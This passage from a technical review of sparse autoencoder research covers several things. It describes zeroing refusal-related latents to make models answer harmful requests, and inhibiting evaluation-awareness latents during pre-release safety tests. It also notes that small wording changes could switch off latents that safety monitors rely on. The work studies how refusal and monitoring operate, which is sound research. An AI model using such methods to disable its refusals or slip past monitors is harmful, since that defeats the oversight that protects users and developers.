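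Morise then uses the SAE's weights to calculate how a small push v along the activations would change all the firing probabilities. The simpler of the method's two versions finds the dense direction u in which a push moves the text fastest from A to B. It then builds a small group of latents, adding at each step the one whose decoder vector most improves the group's approximation of u. It skips near copies of latents already in the group because they improve the approximation very little. The resulting steering vector is almost exactly the projection of u onto the space spanned by the chosen decoder vectors.

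In a safety test on Llama 3.1 8B, A contained harmful responses and B contained harmless ones. Morise used ten latents, four of which fired on dangerous content or on phrases that begin a refusal or an answer. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone who picked latents by their labels would probably have rejected those six.

On 100 jailbreak prompts, the steered model's replies averaged 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, compared with 4.47 to 4.79 in the other conditions, one of which had no steering. These scores are all close to the maximum, which makes the methods hard to tell apart. One language model both selected the texts in A and B and rated the replies. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it could not detect over-refusal.

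Morise's main experiment, which is more informative, used a second version of the method to make a model ask one of seven types of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. With 100 latents at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, between 80% and 100% of the questions were of the intended type. Prompting for the type worked better than steering for two types and worse for five, most clearly for questions about scope (26% with prompting, 93% with steering). However, the steering figures are the best results across many steering strengths, an advantage the prompt didn't have.

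### A group against one direction at the same layer

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared groups of latents with an ordinary dense direction on equal terms, which neither REINS nor Morise's safety test did. They studied refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They ranked the latents of a layer 20 SAE by how similar their decoder vectors were to the refusal direction, then zeroed between 50 and 3,200 of the top-ranked latents. They measured the share of normally refused requests that the model then answered harmfully.

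Removing any single latent had little effect. Removing the one most closely tied to refusal raised the share of harmful answers to at most 4%, and removing the top latents one at a time had an average effect below 0.2%. Removing 200 latents raised the share to roughly 10%, and removing 1,600 raised it to about 22%.

Luo and colleagues used five controls to find out whether the group was a more precise tool than the dense direction.

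**Coherence.** A badly damaged model can produce gibberish that an automatic judge labels unsafe. An unsafe label therefore counted only if the answer also passed a coherence test. With 3,200 latents removed, only 31% of answers passed. A human reader checked 30 answers that were labelled unsafe but had failed the test, and found all of them meaningless.

A second judge, a classifier trained to check whether an answer carries out the harmful request, scored the same outputs. Its scores broadly matched the first judge's on Gemma 2 9B.

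The comparison used settings at which both methods produced about the same share of harmful answers, so any difference had to be in the side effects. Removing 800 latents did about as little damage to other abilities as the dense direction did. Removing 1,600 did more damage, with GSM8K accuracy about 5 points lower.

When settings changed the activations by the same fraction of their length, the latents seemed clearly better, producing 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers.

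**Same layer.** The dense direction in that comparison acted on every layer, while the latents acted on only one. The same total change was therefore spread thinly in one case and concentrated in the other. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with the dense direction restricted to layer 20, and also with only the part of it that the chosen latents' decoder vectors can reproduce:

| Latents removed | Relative size of the change | Harmful answers: latents | Dense direction, reproducible part | Dense direction, whole |
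| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.16 | 13.5% | 14.2% | 17.0% |
| 800 | 0.20 | 16.3% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| 1,600 | 0.31 | 20.9% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

The latents' advantage became a disadvantage that grew with the size of the change. The second judge gave the same ranking. The middle dense column matters most because it rules out the explanation that the latents' decoder vectors can't reproduce the refusal direction. They could reproduce it quite well, but setting the latents to zero also removed a lot that was unrelated to refusal.

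Being able to reproduce the refusal direction is weak evidence that the group of latents represents refusal. The part of the direction that 1,600 latents could reproduce had 84% of its full length. But activations in this model have 3,584 numbers, so 1,600 random vectors would reproduce about 67% of any direction's length. The result for 400 latents is stronger, at 68% compared with about 33% for random vectors.

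### How many latents really matter

Luo and colleagues found that it takes hundreds of latents to change refusal, but this result depends on how they ranked the latents. They used similarity to the refusal direction, which doesn't account for whether a latent is active, and most latents are inactive on any one token. If 100 of the 16,384 latents are active, a random group of 800 contains only about five of them. The groups in this experiment were not random, but the number of latents that had any effect at a particular token was probably far below 800.

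In their own diagnostics, the top 50 latents differed by an average of about half a standard deviation between requests that the model refused and those that it answered. For latents ranked between 2,401 and 3,200, the difference was close to zero. Choosing latents by attribution might therefore achieve the same effect with a much smaller group, and nobody seems to have compared such a group with a dense direction at the same layer and of the same size. Joad and colleagues steered with groups of ten latents, but their results don't settle this because they added an averaged decoder vector, which is a different operation from setting latents to zero.

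Tests of large groups also need a control for damage unrelated to the concept. When Luo and colleagues removed 1,600 random latents, harmful answers stayed below 2%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70% to 38%. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, so a team that checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. Removing the 1,600 latents closest to the refusal direction lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 66%. The side effects therefore depend on which latents are removed, as well as how many.

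Amplifying latents harmed other abilities more than removing them did. Developers would normally want to add refusals, so Luo and colleagues also tested adding them on requests that the model tended to answer. Both methods could reduce harmful answers from 91% to 30%, but the dense direction lowered the GSM8K score by 3 points and the latents lowered it by 19. Luo and colleagues conclude that latents are the more precise tool for removing a behaviour and dense directions for adding one. The claim about removal relies on a comparison with a dense direction that acts on every layer. For Gemma 2 9B, their test at the same layer contradicts that claim.

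### Less certain results on other models

On Llama 3.1 8B, removing latents produced 30 to 38 percentage points more harmful answers than a dense change of the same size. On Gemma 2 27B, removing 1,600 latents led to harmful answers on 75% of the requests, compared with 43% for a dense change twice as large. But in both models the dense direction acted on every layer, and that kind of comparison proved misleading on Gemma 2 9B. The dense direction also barely worked in Llama at any strength, so the gap there may reflect a poor baseline as much as a good group of latents. Luo and colleagues ran the 27B model in a compressed form that could hardly solve GSM8K problems even before they intervened, so they could not measure side effects on that model.

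Results on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, show why the second judge was necessary. After 1,600 latents were removed, the first judge counted 48% of the answers as harmful and coherent, and the second counted 1%. Accuracy on GSM8K was 44 to 50 points lower than with dense changes of the same size. Many of the SAE experiments on refusal use this model, and Luo and colleagues warn against assuming that results on small models carry over to larger ones.

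An experiment on models that process images as well as text gives a different picture of group size. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, studied harm that arises only from the combination of an image and a text. They edited latents in the safety model LlavaGuard and used a classifier on the latents to see whether an example still looked harmful. The figures for harmless examples are the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct label:

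| Edit | Signal of combined harm | Harmless examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random latent set to zero | Unchanged | 0.78 |
| Top-ranked latent set to zero | Gone | 0.00 |
| Top two latents set to zero | Gone | 0.75 |
| Average decoder vector of the top ten removed | Gone | 1.00 |
| Latent 1519, ranked sixth, set to zero | Gone | 1.00 |
| Dense difference in means removed | Gone | 1.00 |

Removing the top latent alone ruined the harmless cases, unlike removing the average of ten. But removing one well-chosen latent or a dense direction worked just as well as removing that average, so the result is better evidence about which latents to choose than about how many. Larger groups weren't reliably better either. Setting the top four or eight latents to zero worked well, but with 16 the classifier labelled every harmless example as explicitly harmful.

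The scores of 1.00 are higher than the 0.78 that harmless examples received when the edit had no effect, so these edits may partly push the classifier towards "harmless" whatever the input. The edits had a much smaller effect on what LlavaGuard wrote. The share of unsafe outputs started above 90% and fell by 3.5 points according to one judge and 7.5 according to another. On Qwen3.5-9B, Park and colleagues found no edit, sparse or dense, that removed the signal and left harmless examples intact.

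### Discovering concepts instead of acting on them

A single latent is appealing largely because a person can read its label, check a few examples and know what an intervention will change, which nobody can do reliably for 800 latents. If a dense direction also has a larger effect for the same amount of change, as in Gemma 2 9B, a developer who wants to control refusal has little reason to use an SAE.

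*Position* defends SAEs while accepting most of these results. It distinguishes tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance from tasks in which the researcher is trying to discover it. Detecting harmful intent and steering towards refusal are tasks of the first kind, for which researchers can collect examples and train a probe or compute a dense direction. SAEs are at a disadvantage on these tasks because they reconstruct activations incompletely. The paper cites an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 tasks, in which classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained directly on activations.

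Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but an SAE gives them a long list of candidates without their having to specify what to look for. The paper's examples include finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, and which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. "Unknown" here means that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that it predicts clicks.

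The "provocative" latent is a good example from safety research. Few people would have thought to build a dense direction for incendiary political writing to explain why a model gives bad health advice or endorses a user's beliefs. Once researchers get the idea from the latent, they can collect examples and test it without the SAE, so it matters much less that the latent may cover only part of the concept.

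The paper does not claim that SAEs are useless for control, and it acknowledges good results on known concepts, including those of Arad and colleagues. Discovery is also limited by what the dictionary contains. Someone who searched the web-text SAE of Kissane and colleagues for unknown concepts could have missed refusal. An SAE can suggest that a concept matters, but failing to find a concept in an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

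### Latents in developers' own safety tests

Anthropic uses SAE latents in its pre-release safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, compares internal representations during training and describes experiments that inhibit representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often during post-training, and that Anthropic steered the model along such latents. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for its Claude Mythos Preview model, also describes multiple latents. Anthropic trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attribution to find the latents that affected its behaviour, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation",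 "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

These uses are closer to discovery than to permanent control, because researchers want to learn why a model behaves as it does in a test. If the model behaves worse when they suppress the latents for evaluation awareness, but not when they suppress random latents, they have learned something important even if the group is incomplete. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may behave well whether or not it suspects a test, or the latents they didn't suppress may still carry the information that it is being tested.

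## How much of a dictionary survives a new seed, size or dataset

If latents were the model's own units, SAEs trained separately on the same model should find the same ones. Researchers have tested this by retraining SAEs with one thing changed, such as the random starting weights, the amount of training data or the number of latents. Part of the dictionary usually reappears, but how much depends heavily on the type of SAE and its settings.

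### A new random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the same block of Pythia 160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE might correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, making the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They ran it once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared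 42% of their latents.

The pairs fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of largely unrelated vectors, so a cut-off between them is a reasonable way to decide which latents count as shared. The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs, and the trend suggested that some would never have one.

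A good label is not enough to show that a latent would reappear in another SAE. One latent without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, fired on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, and shared latents were easier to interpret on average.

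The overlap was smaller in wider SAEs. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that, for an SAE with only 15 latents, an average of 93.3% matched between any two of five seeds.

Overlap also rose with longer training and with fewer latents active on each token. Absorption gets worse under the same conditions, so Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause of the differences between seeds.

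On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), an earlier paper that used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, reported that training was robust to the choice of seed.

### Stable and unstable latents

Comparing two SAEs shows how many latents match, but gives only a rough idea of how reproducible each one is. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared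 in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. In TopK SAEs, about 8% of latents were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

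Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction harmed the model much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for how rarely they fire. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, although many still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. The failure was therefore visible in the latents' reproducibility but not in their automatic labels.

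Very dense SAEs may have hardly any stable latents. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. About 64% of latents had a match in both other runs when 64 were active per token, 56% when 128 were active, and only 3% when 256 were active. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active rarely or never fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

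Lim and colleagues also found that they could partly predict a latent's stability from a single training run. A classifier using six simple statistics ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic, at 82%, was how similar a latent's decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected crowded regions to leave more freedom to place latents differently.

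Most of the stable latents seem to be the same latent found again. Crowded latents could appear stable only because another SAE is likely to have some vector nearby, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents fire at the same times. The values of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best match had almost no correlation.

### More training data

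An SAE's reconstructions can be nearly as good as those of another SAE even though few of their latents match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same two matchings as Paulo and Belrose, with the same cut-off. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

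| Training tokens | TopK variant: same partner in both matchings | TopK variant: shared | ReLU: same partner in both matchings | ReLU: shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Many latents had a recognisable counterpart long before the two vectors were close, but such counterparts can have quite different meanings. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the SAE trained on the smaller dataset responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

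These figures may even overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so a similar caution applies to them.

With 5 million tokens, both the reconstructions and the accuracy of a probe limited to the best latent for a concept were already close to the reference. A retrained SAE may therefore contain an equally good latent for the concept, but a developer would have to search for it again.

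The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. Kissane and colleagues found a single good refusal latent in an SAE trained on chat data, but not in one trained on web text.

### A larger dictionary

A larger SAE could divide the same information as a smaller one more finely (feature splitting), or it could represent information the smaller one misses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these apart in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used eight ReLU SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each.

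Stitching inserts a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose an activation is p + q, where p and q are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the small SAE reconstructs only p. Its squared error is 1. Inserting a latent that adds q reduces the error to 0, so this latent supplies information the small SAE lacked. Inserting instead a latent that adds p, which the small SAE already reconstructs, changes the reconstruction to 2p and raises the error to 2.

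Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the larger SAE's latents by their decoder vectors. They called a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Reconstruction latents mostly repeat what the smaller SAE has, so they were swapped with their counterparts there instead of being added. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and for two Gemma Scope SAEs they had to lower it to 0.4.

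Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with those in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One was a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, error was 0.59 higher than usual in the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher in the larger one. The smaller SAE had therefore missed part of the information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

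Latents matched much better between SAEs of the same size, with 94% above the 0.7 cut-off. Changing the size can therefore change the dictionary even for a type of SAE that is robust to a new seed. However, evidence from 2026 suggests that many latents persist across sizes.

Some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that those in the larger SAEs combine simpler concepts. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 decoder vectors. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

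To test whether such descriptions make sense, they gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents those labels described. It answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size.

This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries often have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the model has no separate feature for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even a feature that the model uses as a unit could share components with related features, because similar things often have similar representations.

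### Adding one adjective

Even within one dictionary, a slight change in a text's meaning can greatly change the set of active latents. In August 2026, Bolik and colleagues compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If an activation were a list of concepts, the second sentence should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow".

They looked only at the tokens of the noun and calculated

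lost share = (latents active in the first sentence but not the second) / (latents active in the first sentence)

The experiment used 200 sequences, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and tested eight language models with up to 27 billion parameters. The adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. This share rose with the number of adjectives and was usually higher in later layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the latents.

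SAEs can behave as expected in simpler conditions. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known directions together, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the latents for both parts. (A TopK SAE can't fully pass the test, because every latent that switches on pushes another one out. Most of the SAEs in the study don't have this restriction.)

This result suggests that the list of active latents is not a reliable list of the concepts a model represents. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a missing latent is not good evidence that the concept is missing. But the share of latents lost may overstate the change, because it ignores how active each latent was. A latent whose value drops from slightly above its threshold to slightly below counts as completely lost. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers had already been active in an earlier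 layer. At the noun, about 80% of these were close to their thresholds and not strongly suppressed.

Some of the lost latents may also have responded to the noun's grammatical position rather than to shovels. The noun follows "a" in the first sentence and an adjective in the second, so a latent for nouns directly after "a" should switch off. The first adjective usually caused a larger loss than each later one, which fits this explanation.

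Bolik and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was absorption, where a latent for yellow tools, for example, fires in place of one for tools. Losses were similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, but this comparison is weak because the other SAEs were trained on different language models. The second was interference between overlapping latents, which could produce losses of a similar size in some layers but did not reproduce the increase with depth.

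They did not test harmful requests. If latents for harm behave the same way, adding a harmless detail to a request could switch off a latent that a monitor depends on, without changing what the user wants.

### The same plane with different latents

Two dictionaries can share no latents and still represent the same information. Suppose a concept takes many values, spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Dictionary A has three latents for it, with decoder vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. Dictionary B has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents.

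Every latent in A is at least 60° from every latent in B, so their cosine similarities are never above 0.5 and none count as shared. But rotating the plane by 60° turns A into B and leaves data evenly distributed around a circle unchanged. The two dictionaries therefore have the same average reconstruction error and sparsity, and so the same loss. Training can recover the same plane each time but with different latents.

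Now take the value of the concept at 0°, which is the point (1, 0):

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder vectors of the active latents | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) |
| Their values | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Left along (1, 0) after ablating one active latent | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left along (1, 0) after removing the direction (1, 0) itself | 0 | 0 |

A researcher using A would conclude that this value has one latent and that ablating it removes the value completely. With B, the researcher would find two latents, and ablating either one would leave half of the value behind. Both conclusions would be correct about the dictionary used, even though the language model is the same.

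If the activations occurred only at 0°, 120° and 240°, A would need one active latent where B needs two, so A would have a lower loss. An SAE that ended up with B would have failed to find the best dictionary. Disagreement between seeds can therefore mean that no single dictionary is best or that training missed the best one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs converge to the same latents as their training data grows, provided that only one dictionary is best (ignoring the order of its latents) and that training finds it. Nobody has shown that both conditions hold for real language models. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to training, which can stop at any of the loss's many local minima.

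Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence of stable subspaces. They trained SAEs on synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in the same plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable latents from one seed also captured the unstable latents from other seeds well. However, the unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace that large would capture much of almost any set of vectors, so this is weak evidence that any single concept has its own small, stable subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

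Stability doesn't prove that a latent is one of the model's own units either. SAEs trained with different seeds minimize the same loss, so they can easily make the same mistakes. If absorption lowers the loss, it should do so for every seed, so a general latent that doesn't fire on the word "short" could reappear each time with the same gap. Steering along an unstable latent's decoder vector may still work, even if no other SAE would find that latent.

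### Monitors after retraining

O'Brien and colleagues amplified latent 22373, a refusal latent, in Phi-3 Mini. That number is only the latent's position in one SAE. In an SAE trained with a different seed, latent 22373 would probably represent something unrelated. A monitor that reads a latent by its index would keep running if the SAE were replaced, but its alarms would no longer track the intended concept.

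A developer can avoid this by keeping the old SAE as long as the language model stays the same. Steering requires only the latent's decoder vector, which can be added to the activations without the SAE. If the developer updates the language model, the old SAE may no longer fit the new activations, so they have to find the latents again and repeat the tests of detection, control and side effects.

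Matching by cosine similarity can help find a latent's counterpart in a new dictionary, but it can't replace the tests. If the new vector has a similarity of 0.7 with the old one, steering along it moves the activation slightly further at right angles to the old direction than along it. Many latents may have no match. If a monitor combined ten latents, and each had the 42% chance of a match that Paulo and Belrose measured, about four would have a counterpart.

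Nobody seems to have measured whether refusal latents are more or less stable than average. They might be less stable, because unstable latents tend to fire rarely and harmful requests are rare in ordinary text. But Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone is a weak predictor of stability, with a ranking accuracy of only 61%.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest building a more stable dictionary from several SAEs. They pooled the latents, removed near duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and consisted mostly of stable latents. The method requires training several SAEs instead of one, which is much easier for GPT-2 than for a commercial model.

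The number of latents that a concept occupies also depends on the dictionary. Joad and colleagues steered refusal best with about ten latents, and Dalili and Mahdavi counted 77 latents for the concept of months, but a new seed or width could change either number even if the language model stayed the same. Researchers would have to repeat the count with several seeds and widths, and compare the subspaces that the latents span, to find out how much of it comes from the model.

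## Whether a unique set of features exists

When two SAEs trained on the same model learn different latents, training may have failed to find the correct set of features, or there may be no single correct set. The term "true features" can mean several things, and a set of features could be true in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of a true basis

*The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a model that represents three kinds of shape, each in three possible colours. Suppose also that the model's only task is to raise an alarm when it sees a red triangle.

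| What "true features" could mean | In the example | Evidence it would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sparsest exact description | Six features with two active, or nine combinations with one active | A proof that only one description is the sparsest, and SAEs that keep finding it |
| The variables the model computes with | Red triangle or not | Interventions in which changing these variables changes the output as expected |
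| The units most useful to people | Probably colours and shapes | People who do better at a task with these units than with others |

"Sparsest" is ambiguous, because using fewer active features requires a larger dictionary. The variables a model computes with may also be hard to recognise. Smith points out that a program that repeats a step keeps a counter, which the program needs but which corresponds to nothing in its input or output. A latent for such a counter would look meaningless to someone who read only the texts that activate it. A linguist and a content moderator would probably want different units, so there may be no single most useful set.

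Proofs of uniqueness are about the sparsest description, so they apply to the variables a model uses in its computation only if the model happens to use that description.

### When the sparsest description is unique

The most ambitious case for uniqueness comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds each activation from a fixed stock of M features, which they call atoms:

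activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of atom i, and its strength zᵢ is never negative. At most K atoms are present at a time. Their uniqueness theorem also needs two conditions:

- **Distinct directions:** no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. This ensures that an activation can't have two different descriptions that use K atoms each.
- **Rich data:** every set of K atoms can occur together, with strengths that vary freely.

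The coloured shapes show why the strengths have to vary independently. If "red" and "triangle" always had the same strength, all red triangles would lie on one line, and a single "red triangle" latent could represent them exactly. If the two strengths vary independently, red triangles fill a two-dimensional region, and no finite number of latents can represent all of them exactly with only one latent active at a time.

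Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues prove that any other dictionary with distinct directions that describes every activation exactly is less efficient. It needs at least K active latents, or at least 2K on some input if it has fewer than M latents in total. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

The conditions are strict. Any K atoms must be able to occur together, so no two can be mutually exclusive, as two colours of the same shape would be. The reconstruction must also be exact, but SAEs on language models always leave some error. Related results have the same limitation. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a proof that a TopK SAE's features are unique, apart from their order and scale, if the SAE reaches exact sparsity and zero error. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number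 of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that fits.

### Trees, sidewalks and growing dictionaries

In practice, an SAE probably has far fewer latents than the model has atoms. Peng and colleagues argue that such an SAE should learn the most common atoms rather than mixtures of atoms.

They compare the SAE to someone who has to describe daily life with a small vocabulary. If this person sees a tree by a sidewalk every day, the word "sidewalktree" is useful because it replaces two words. But describing a tree on its own would then take "sidewalktree" plus a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk, when "tree" alone would be enough. Once trees and sidewalks appear separately often enough, having a word for each makes descriptions shorter overall.

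A second theorem makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, with the atoms ordered from most to least common. An SAE with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The sum covers the atoms that are too rare to be among the top m. It shrinks as the SAE grows, so more atoms qualify. If frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², for example, the sum is roughly proportional to 1/m, and an SAE with four times as many latents is guaranteed to recover twice as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

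This theorem holds even with some reconstruction error, but the SAE has to use the right number of active latents and come reasonably close to the lowest possible error. Any two atoms must also sometimes occur separately. A third theorem relaxes that requirement for nested features, such as "dog" and "pet". Under this theorem, a large enough SAE will have one latent that fires for pets and another that fires for dogs.

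The theorem for nested features covers when the latents fire, but not their decoder vectors. Suppose an activation contains one unit of "pet", p, and one of "dog", c. An SAE could represent it as p + c or as 1.5p + (c − 0.5p). The same two latents are active in both cases, but in the second, ablating the "dog" latent leaves 1.5p instead of p, which strengthens "pet". A latent can therefore detect a concept perfectly and still be an imprecise way to control it, even in a dictionary that satisfies the theorem.

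### Tests on text-embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, produced with two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the decoder vectors for the Gemini model and 69.4% of those for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Comparing when and how strongly latents fire instead gave shares of 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

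The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different texts would share latents. Across pairs of SAEs trained on different collections, 26–59% of decoder vectors had a match. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, at most 15% had a match, and usually close to zero. Similarity between the collections therefore does not fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

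The third prediction was that a general latent lost to feature splitting would come back in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues tested this with word beginnings, places and species. For the prefix "a" in the Gemini model, they measured how often the best general latent fired on four narrower prefixes:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Narrower prefixes with their own latent |
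| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% | None |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% | "ab", "ap", "as" |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% | All four |

The middle row shows the pattern expected from absorption, and in the last row the general latent reappears alongside the specific ones. However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. The dip therefore seems to come mainly from too few active latents, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that most SAEs have too low an L0.

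These results count against the idea that larger SAEs only split concepts into finer ones. They are weaker evidence for atoms, because the constant C is unknown and the theory therefore doesn't predict what share of latents should match. A result of 40% would have fitted as well as 70%. SAEs with similar training objectives could also make the same mistakes at every size.

The choice of models also limits the results. A text-embedding model turns a whole text into one vector and doesn't write replies, so it can't refuse anything. Peng and colleagues suggest studying residual streams next. They also didn't intervene on any of the latents, so the tests don't show that either model computes with them.

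### Counting latents or adding up their values

The return of the general latent seems to conflict with a proof by Dorrell (2026) in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. The proof covers SAEs with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' values. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another one is. An optimal SAE of any size therefore couldn't have both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that fires on only some of the same inputs.

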